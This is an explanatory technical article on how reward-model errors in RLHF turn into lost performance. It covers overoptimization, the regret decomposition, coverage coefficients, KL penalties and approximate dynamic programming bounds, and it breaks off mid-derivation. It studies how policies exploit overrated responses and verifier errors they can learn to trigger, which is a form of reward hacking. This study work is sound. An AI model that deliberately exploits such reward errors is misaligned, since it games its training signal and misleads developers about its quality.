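# Which reward model errors do most damage to the policy trained against them

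## What is a reward model, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of a next word. Developers train it on human judgments, then train a second language model to write responses that it scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), today's wider set of "post-training" techniques developed around RLHF.

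Text generation has no rules that supply a reward, as the rules of a board game do. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that it has every other part of a reinforcement learning problem: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with that token added. The missing reward has to come from data. The data usually consist of comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

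A reward model learns to estimate the quality of responses from limited data, so it scores some of them wrongly. In most uses of machine learning, a wrong prediction affects only the case it was made for. But a policy is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### The training pipeline

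Most later work follows the recipe of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3 and fine-tuned it on answers that hired labelers had written, covering about 13,000 prompts. The model at the end of this stage is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. For a language model it means the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$.)

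Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a labeler preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap:

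$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other. Each update raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, most strongly for pairs that the current scores rank in the wrong order.

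Labels of this kind are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers who supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time.

What remains is to optimize against the scores, and there are two common ways to do it. *Policy gradient* training samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above the policy's current average while lowering that of the rest:

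$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y')]\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm of this family, PPO, which restrains how far the policy moves in one update. They also subtracted a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the reference policy, so that the full objective became

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

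This leaves out an extra term that some of their runs used to preserve general language skills. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. A value of 2 means the new policy's responses are, as a geometric average, about seven times more likely under the new policy than under the reference policy. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on responses from the reference policy, and that training provides little information about responses far from them.

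*Best-of-N* draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which grows slowly, from about 1.8 at $N = 16$ to 5.9 at $N = 1000$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study that took $N$ up to 2048, found that human labelers judged best-of-N and PPO outputs about equally good at the same average score, although PPO had moved farther from its starting point. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while policy gradient also responds to their spacing, so a distortion that preserves every ranking may affect policy gradient but has no effect on best-of-N.

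For mathematics and code, developers often replace the learned reward model with a *verifier*, a program or language model that marks each answer right or wrong. Verifiers make mistakes too, since unit tests are incomplete and answer parsers misread formats. They are also convenient for experiments, because many of these tasks have known correct answers to check against.

### Definitions

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
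|---|---|---|
| True reward | $r^*(x,y)$ | The score a response deserves by the standard we care about |
| Proxy reward | $\hat r(x,y)$ | The score the reward model gives |
| Reward error | $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ | Positive for an overestimate, negative for an underestimate |
| Value of a policy | $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$ | Average true reward of its responses |
| Regret | $J(\pi_{c}) - J(\hat\pi)$ | True reward lost by using the optimized policy $\hat\pi$ instead of a good comparator policy $\pi_c$, often the best available |
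| Ranking accuracy | $\Pr_{(y,y')\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y'))\big]$ | Share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly |
| Mean squared error | $\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(x,y)^2]$ | Average squared reward error on the reference policy's responses |

Nobody observes the true reward $r^*$ directly, so experimenters usually simulate it with a larger reward model or an answer key. Ranking accuracy is popular partly because measuring it doesn't require $r^*$. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that it needs only preference labels, which people can supply.

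A reward model's accuracy depends on $D$, the distribution of prompts and responses it is measured on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed collection of prompts and responses, whereas in training the reward model scores whatever the current policy produces on the training prompts. Its accuracy can be quite different on the two.

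### The features of an error

A reward model can be wrong about responses that the reference policy gives often, or about responses so rare that no one has seen them. How much errors on rare responses matter depends on the optimization method and on the reference policy's *coverage*, which is roughly how often it already produces the responses that a better policy would give.

Reward model errors vary in size as well as location. A reward model can be slightly wrong on almost all responses, or exact on almost all and very wrong on a few, which gives its error distribution a long tail. Errors also vary in sign. An overestimate pushes the policy toward a response, and an underestimate pushes it away from one that may have been good. For verifiers, these errors are called false positives (accepting a wrong answer) and false negatives (rejecting a right one).

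Errors can be random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines both precisely for verifiers. Random noise flips the verdict with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the policy can do nothing to provoke it. A systematic error is determined by the prompt and response, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. For example, a verifier might accept any answer that contains a certain keyword.

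Learned reward models have many systematic errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a major benchmark. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. They also padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to nearly 480 and checked whether the models still preferred them to incorrect ones. An older model favored the padded answers, showing the familiar bias toward length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and gave correct answers lower scores for being long.

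A reward model can make the same error on every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant $b(x)$ to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, and comparisons cannot determine their absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by shifting their scores so that the labelers' own answers averaged zero. Adding $b(x)$ does no harm in best-of-N, where the winner stays the same, or in the policy gradient above, where it cancels against the average. But it counts toward mean squared error, which can therefore be large even for a reward model that ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly.

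The remaining feature is how the error changes as the policy changes. Even a fixed reward model's error rate on the policy's responses can change during training. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that were close to the right one. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, although the verifier had not changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why collecting more comparisons of the reference policy's responses may not help. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will settle on the best approximation for those responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

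However, a reward does not always become less accurate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a 100-step run against a judge whose scores are calibrated probabilities of correctness. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, based on checking all 25,600 sampled answers against the answer key. The run was short and the model was small, but the result shows that a reward can stay accurate on responses it was never calibrated on.

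Ranking accuracy and mean squared error each average a reward model's errors over one distribution, which can hide important differences between models. Suppose, for example, that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reward model A is off by 0.1, up or down at random, on every response. Reward model B is exact except on one response, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 10. The reference policy produces that response once in 10,000 draws. Both models have a mean squared error of 0.01, and B's ranking accuracy on pairs from the reference policy is at least 99.98%, very likely better than A's. Best-of-16 sampling with B selects the worthless response on about one prompt in 600. Best-of-10,000 sampling with B selects it 63% of the time, while with A the selected response is never more than 0.2 below the best in the sample.

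### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens when optimization goes too far. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against the proxies with best-of-N and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

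As the policy moved away from its starting point, the two scores parted. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance moved and the starting gold score set to zero, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

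The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $N = 1000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$ and better gold scores. More surprisingly, larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same KL distance.

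Gao and colleagues also interpreted the constants. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in proxy score would be noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance, but the true reward would never fall. It did fall, so there must have been other kinds of error. They attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, where patterns such as "longer answers are better" stop holding. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the experiments did not sort the errors by kind. The gold model also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

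Later work has found the same rise and fall well beyond the GPT-3 models of 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences with no separate reward model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* presents the rise and fall as the recurring shape of RLHF runs, in which training reward climbs while downstream evaluations peak and decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from about 2.5 to 3.6, so collecting more labels of the same kind raises the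 peak slowly.

All these curves relate true reward to the distance moved and to the size of the proxy or its dataset. But a bigger proxy, or one with more data, may differ from a smaller one in every feature of its errors, and the curves cannot separate the effects of those features. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal average loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization. If that were true in general, the finer features would be unimportant, but the example of A and B suggests that they matter. These features include where a reward model's errors lie, how large they are, whether they make the reward too high or too low, and how likely the policy is to reach them. The open question is whether they predict the policy's regret better than average accuracy does, and if so, which matters most.

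## How does an error in the scores become a loss in performance?

An error in a reward model's scores lowers true reward only if it changes which responses the optimized policy gives.

### The regret decomposition

Take one prompt $x$, an optimized policy $\hat\pi$ and a comparator policy $\pi_c$. Adding and subtracting each policy's average proxy reward in the definition of regret gives

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}[r^* - \hat r]}_{\text{underestimate of the comparator's responses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]}_{\text{overestimate of the optimized policy's responses}} - \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}[\hat r]\big)}_{\text{optimized policy's lead in proxy reward}}$$

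The equation is exact and holds for any two policies and any two reward functions. With many prompts, each term becomes an average over prompts. Errors on responses that neither policy gives do not appear in it.

A fully successful optimizer finds the policy with the highest average proxy reward, so that policy scores at least as high as the comparator. Its regret is then at most the underestimate of the comparator's reward plus the overestimate of its own. If training stops early, the policy can score below the comparator, and the shortfall adds to its regret.

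In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved a version of this decomposition for multi-step offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm has to learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. They found the overestimate harder to control than the underestimate. The comparator does not depend on the data, so if each estimate is right on average, the errors on the comparator's actions average to zero across possible datasets. But the optimizer favors actions whose estimates happen to be too high.

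For example, suppose that ten actions have the same true reward and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. This doesn't reduce performance, because the winner's lead in proxy reward is inflated by the same 1.5 and the terms cancel. Noise does reduce performance when a bad action has a noisier estimate than the good ones. In Jin and colleagues' illustration, an action with a true reward of zero gets the highest estimate only because the dataset contains few samples of it.

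### Four responses and three reward models

The same thing can happen with a reward model. Suppose that a prompt has four possible responses:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Model 1's score | Model 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Model 1 is correct except that it gives the worthless response D the top score. Model 2 swaps the scores of A and B. Model 3 scores every response 0.032 too high or too low. The best available policy, which always answers C, is the baseline for comparison. A full optimizer, with no penalty and no limit on training, always gives the response with the highest score.

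| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 99.7% | 51.6% | 100% |
| Mean squared error | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Full optimizer's response | D | C | C |
| Regret | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking accuracy here is measured on pairs of distinct responses sampled from the reference policy. Model 1 misranks only pairs that include D, which make up 0.3% of the total. Model 2 misranks only A and B, but these are the two most common responses, and pairs of them make up 48% of the total. Model 3 ranks every pair correctly, because the closest true rewards are 0.1 apart and its errors can narrow a gap by at most 0.064.

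The decomposition explains the regrets. Model 1 scores C correctly, so the underestimate is 0. It overrates D by 1, and D's proxy reward is 0.1 higher than C's, so the regret is 0 + 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With Model 2, the optimized policy and the comparator both answer C, so the terms cancel and the regret is 0. Model 2's mistake about A and B has no effect because the policy gives neither answer.

Both average measures rate Model 1 well above Model 2, although only Model 1 leads to any loss. Mean squared error also fails to separate Model 1 from Model 3. Ranking accuracy puts Model 3 ahead of Model 1, but only by 0.3 percentage points, which would be easy to miss on a benchmark. These numbers were chosen to make the measures disagree, so they show that disagreement is possible, but not how often it happens with real reward models.

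### Why a shared offset cancels

If all of Model 3's errors have the same sign, it either adds 0.032 to every score or subtracts 0.032 from every score. More generally, suppose that a reward model adds $b(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$. The underestimate of the comparator's responses falls by $b(x)$, the overestimate of the optimized policy's responses rises by $b(x)$, and the lead stays the same, so regret doesn't change, however large $b(x)$ is.

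A KL penalty does not change this. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions have the same optimal policy under the penalty if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

The offset cancels only when comparing responses to the same prompt. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts, and there an offset can change which responses they keep. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people have rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for other, separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves the ranking of responses within each prompt unchanged.

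They then kept the top-scoring 30% of the pool. For all six of their main reward models, the subtraction lowered the average rating of the selected responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Responses selected with the original scores had averaged 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for random selection, so the worst-affected model lost most of its advantage over chance. A reward model's average score for a prompt evidently carries some information about how good the responses to that prompt are. Pairwise accuracy cannot measure this information, which is also unnecessary for optimizing a policy on a fixed set of prompts.

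### From average error to the error a policy meets

The decomposition depends on errors averaged over the comparator's and the optimized policy's responses. Developers usually measure errors on the reference policy's responses instead. To get from one to the other, weight each response by its density ratio, which is how many times likelier it is under the policy $\pi$ than under the reference policy. In terms of the reward error $e$,

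$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,|e(x,y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right]$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Applied here, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|e|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^2\big]} \;=\; \sqrt{C^\pi \cdot \text{MSE}}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

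MSE is the mean squared error, and $C^\pi$ is the policy's *coverage coefficient*. The coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as the policy moves toward responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For a policy that always gives the same response, it is 1 divided by that response's reference probability. It is 2 for a policy that always answers A, about 5 for one that always answers C, and 1,000 for one that always answers D.

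Using the inequality for both policies bounds the regret of any optimized policy that does not trail the comparator in proxy reward:

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi_c} \cdot \text{MSE}} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi} \cdot \text{MSE}}$$

The bound is 1.07 for Model 1, close to the actual regret of 0.9. It is 0.40 for Model 2 and 0.14 for Model 3, where the actual regret is 0. A developer could therefore correctly identify Model 1 as the dangerous one from the bound, but not from mean squared error alone. Almost all of the difference between the bounds comes from the optimized policy's coverage coefficient. A developer can calculate that coefficient without knowing the true reward, since it depends only on the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses.

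The bound is loose for Models 2 and 3 because it allows for the worst possible placement of the errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what that placement is. For a given mean squared error, the most damaging error on each response is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x) - \pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The worst error overrates responses that the optimized policy gives more often than the comparator, underrates those that the comparator gives more often, and is largest on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If the optimized policy always answers D, the comparator always answers C, and the mean squared error is 0.001, the worst error overrates D by 0.998 and underrates C by 0.005. Model 1's error is almost the same.

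Real errors are not necessarily placed this badly, and Huang and colleagues note that bounds built on mean squared error may be conservative. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not affect regret, so subtracting each prompt's average error before squaring tightens the bound. The bound then uses the variance of the errors instead of their mean square. If Model 3 adds 0.032 to every score, this variance is zero, and the bound correctly gives zero regret.

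### How far the policy has to move

A full optimizer is an extreme case. Best-of-N can select D only if D is among the $N$ samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. With Model 1's scores, best-of-N does as follows:

| N | Chance of drawing D | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
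| 100 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

This is a small example of overoptimization. As $N$ increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at about 0.88 when $N$ is 19 and then falls. At $N = 10$, most of the regret comes from samples that don't include C, so the policy has a lower proxy reward than the comparator. By $N = 1{,}000$, all of the regret comes from D.

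The amount of optimization can change which reward model is better. With Model 2, which confuses A and B, best-of-4 earns an average true reward of 0.74, compared with 0.77 for Model 1. Samples of four often contain no C, and then the order of A and B matters. Model 1 stays ahead up to $N = 10$, after which Model 2 is better and its true reward keeps rising toward 0.9. The model with higher ranking accuracy is therefore better only under light optimization. This makes sense because accuracy is measured on the reference policy's responses, and light optimization doesn't move far from them.

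Best-of-N limits how far the policy can move from the reference, because a response's chance of appearing among $N$ samples is at most $N$ times its reference probability. No density ratio can therefore exceed $N$, and by the inequality above, the average error on the selected responses is at most $\sqrt{N \cdot \text{MSE}}$. Huang and colleagues' regret theorems start from this bound.

A KL penalty limits the policy differently. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so $\hat r - \lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives the standard formula that Rafailov and colleagues build on:

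$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

An offset $b(x)$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels here too. With Model 1's scores, weakening the penalty has this effect:

| Penalty strength λ | Probability of D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
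| 1 | 0.15% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 43% | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |

Most of the change happens as $\lambda$ falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The ratio of D's probability to C's is $\tfrac{0.001}{0.199}\,e^{0.1/\lambda}$, where 0.1 is D's lead in score. D starts 199 times less likely than C and overtakes it when $\lambda$ falls below $0.1/\ln 199$, or about 0.019. In general, a rarer response needs a larger lead or a weaker penalty to overtake a more common one. Because the lead is in the exponent, the rarer response's probability rises quickly once it starts to catch up.

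Training would reach these policies if it ran to completion. It may stop long before that, possibly without ever sampling D. Shang and colleagues prove that responses with low probability under the initial policy have a negligible effect on policy gradient.

### Why near-ties make the policy jump

Without a penalty, a small change in one score can switch the policy entirely from one answer to another. If Model 1 scored D at 0.899 instead of 1, the full optimizer would always answer C. At 0.901, it would always answer D, so a difference of 0.002 cuts the true reward from 0.9 to 0. The highest available proxy reward rises only from 0.9 to 0.901, so someone watching only that number would see nothing wrong.

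*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes this behavior for models that write one token at a time. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the best achievable value changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The optimal policy changes smoothly as long as a single action is clearly best. In the example, C's true reward is 0.3 above that of the next-best response, so C keeps the highest score if every error is smaller than 0.15.

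When several actions tie for best, however, an arbitrarily small change in reward can break the tie. If a policy divides its probability equally among $m$ tied actions, the slightest bonus for one of them will move $(m-1)/m$ of the probability to that action. With ten tied actions, that is 90%.

Xu argues that ties are common in language generation because many wordings are equally acceptable. Ties also arise when a reward leaves something out. For example, a reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to two responses with the same answer, even if only one follows the user's formatting instructions. A small formatting bonus or length penalty can then cause an abrupt change in style, which developers can use deliberately. Much of Xu's evidence that real models behave this way comes from reinterpreting other researchers' findings, so it is uncertain how many of the abrupt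 changes seen in practice come from ties.

An abrupt change in behavior can lose little true reward, as when the optimizer switches between two responses that are almost equally good. If every score is within $\delta$ of the truth, the decomposition limits the full optimizer's regret to $2\delta$, however abruptly its choice changes. The switch from C to D loses much more because the scores are nearly tied while the true rewards are 0.9 apart. At least one of the two scores must therefore have a large error, and that error was there before the last 0.002 caused the switch.

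With a penalty, the policy changes gradually as the scores change, instead of jumping. Xu proves this for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. The same argument applies to the KL penalty, since the reference policy only adds a fixed term to the exponent. For a single choice among complete responses, changing every score by at most $\delta$ moves at most $\delta/(2\lambda)$ of the policy's probability. At $\lambda = 0.05$, raising D's score from 0.899 to 0.901 increases its probability from 0.49% to 0.51%.

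The penalty that produces this smoothness also limits how far the policy shifts toward responses whose high scores are correct. At $\lambda = 1$ the average true reward would be only 0.63 even if every score were correct. A weaker penalty restricts the policy less but makes the slope steeper. At $\lambda = 0.01$, raising D's score from 0.94 to 0.96 raises its probability from 22% to 67%.

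## What did approximate dynamic programming show about where errors hurt?

The regret bound above combines a reward model's mean squared error with a coverage coefficient. Bounds of this form come from approximate dynamic programming, which studies how to plan long sequences of decisions using imperfect estimates. Researchers in the field wanted to know which errors in those estimates lead to bad decisions, and they gradually replaced bounds that depended on the single largest error with bounds that depend on where the errors lie.

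### Planning with imperfect values

At each step of a sequential problem, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ makes a reward $t$ steps away count for $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This is also roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

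A *value function* gives the discounted total reward that a policy can expect from each state onward. An agent that knew $V^*$, the value function of the best policy, could act optimally by looking one step ahead and taking the action with the highest $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$. An agent acts *greedily* on an estimated value function when it chooses actions this way with the estimate in place of $V^*$.

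*Value iteration* finds $V^*$ by starting from any guess and repeating

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_k(s')]\Big)$$

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. *Policy iteration* instead computes the current policy's value function, switches to the policy that acts greedily on it, and repeats.

Most problems of interest have too many states to run either method exactly. Approximate value iteration computes the right-hand side at a sample of states, fits a regression model to the results, and uses the model as $V_{k+1}$. The gap between the exact right-hand side and the fitted model is that round's *Bellman error*. Each round adds a new error, and later rounds build on it.

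The classical bound uses the largest Bellman error. If it never exceeds $\varepsilon$ at any state in any round, then after enough rounds the greedy policy $\pi$ satisfies, at every state,

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives a two-step proof. First, each round multiplies the existing error by at most $\gamma$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$ of new error, so the error in the values settles at no more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Second, acting greedily on values that are wrong by up to $\eta$ loses at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$. The 2 appears because the values can be too low after the best action and too high after the chosen one. The agent can repeat this mistake at every step, so the loss gains a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

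The multiplier is 180 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 19,800 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and errors of up to 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 18, although the total reward cannot exceed 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss unless the largest error is below about 0.005.

### From the largest error to the average

Regression methods minimize an average loss, so they give little control over the largest error. A model can fit almost every state well and be far off at a few. With $N$ states, the largest error can be $N$ times the average absolute error, but substituting $N$ times the average for the largest error makes the bound useless for large problems. Szepesvari and Munos write in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* that requiring good accuracy over the whole state space is "both unrealistic and unnecessary".

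Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, replaced the largest error in the bound with an average over a distribution $\mu$ of states, usually the distribution of the training data. The new bound grows with a coefficient equal to the largest value of $P(s' \mid s,a)/\mu(s')$ over all states and actions, where $P$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The coefficient is small when transitions are noisy enough that no action makes any one state very likely. If some action leads to a particular state with certainty and the data cover $N$ states evenly, the coefficient is $N$, and the new bound is no better than converting from the largest error. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a strict coefficient of this kind *pushforward concentrability* and notes that less strict versions can be arbitrarily smaller.

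Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, used a less strict version. Suppose that an agent starts in a state drawn from a distribution $\rho$ and follows any sequence of policies for $m$ steps. Let $c(m)$ be the largest ratio, over all such sequences and all states, between the probability of ending up in a state and that state's probability under $\mu$. The *concentrability coefficient* is

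$$C = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{m \ge 1} m\,\gamma^{m-1}\,c(m)$$

The weights add up to 1, so $C$ is a weighted average of the ratios, with little weight on very distant steps. If the average absolute Bellman error under $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in every round, the average loss from $\rho$ is eventually at most $\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ instead bounds the root-mean-square error, $\sqrt{C}$ replaces $C$. The full theorem adds terms for the limited number of samples and rounds. An error at a rarely sampled state barely affects the average error, but it can do a lot of harm if many paths lead to that state, and $C$ measures how large this effect can be.

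Munos's 2007 paper shows the benefit on a chain of $N$ states with a reward of 1 at each end and nothing in between. The agent chooses left or right, and the move succeeds 90% of the time. The model can represent only straight lines. A line at height zero is wrong by 1 at the two ends and correct elsewhere, so its average error is $2/N$. The line that minimizes the largest error is flat at one half and is wrong by one half everywhere. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the classical bound is therefore 90 for any chain length. The coefficient $C$ is at most about 18 for every $N$, since an agent that always goes left gathers probability at the end only slowly. With 100,000 states, the average-error bound is about 0.07.

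This gain depends on the environment. If one policy sends every state directly to the same state, $C$ rises to $N$ and the advantage disappears. Deterministic transitions do not always raise $C$, however. Munos also considers problems in which every policy permutes the states, so that no two states lead to the same one. The stricter coefficient from 2003 is $N$ there, but $C$ is 1, because a uniform distribution over the states stays uniform.

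### Average density ratios and late errors

The ratio inside $c(m)$ is a density ratio like the one used earlier for responses, with states in place of responses. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, proved that its largest value is not needed. They replaced it with the root-mean-square ratio under the data distribution,

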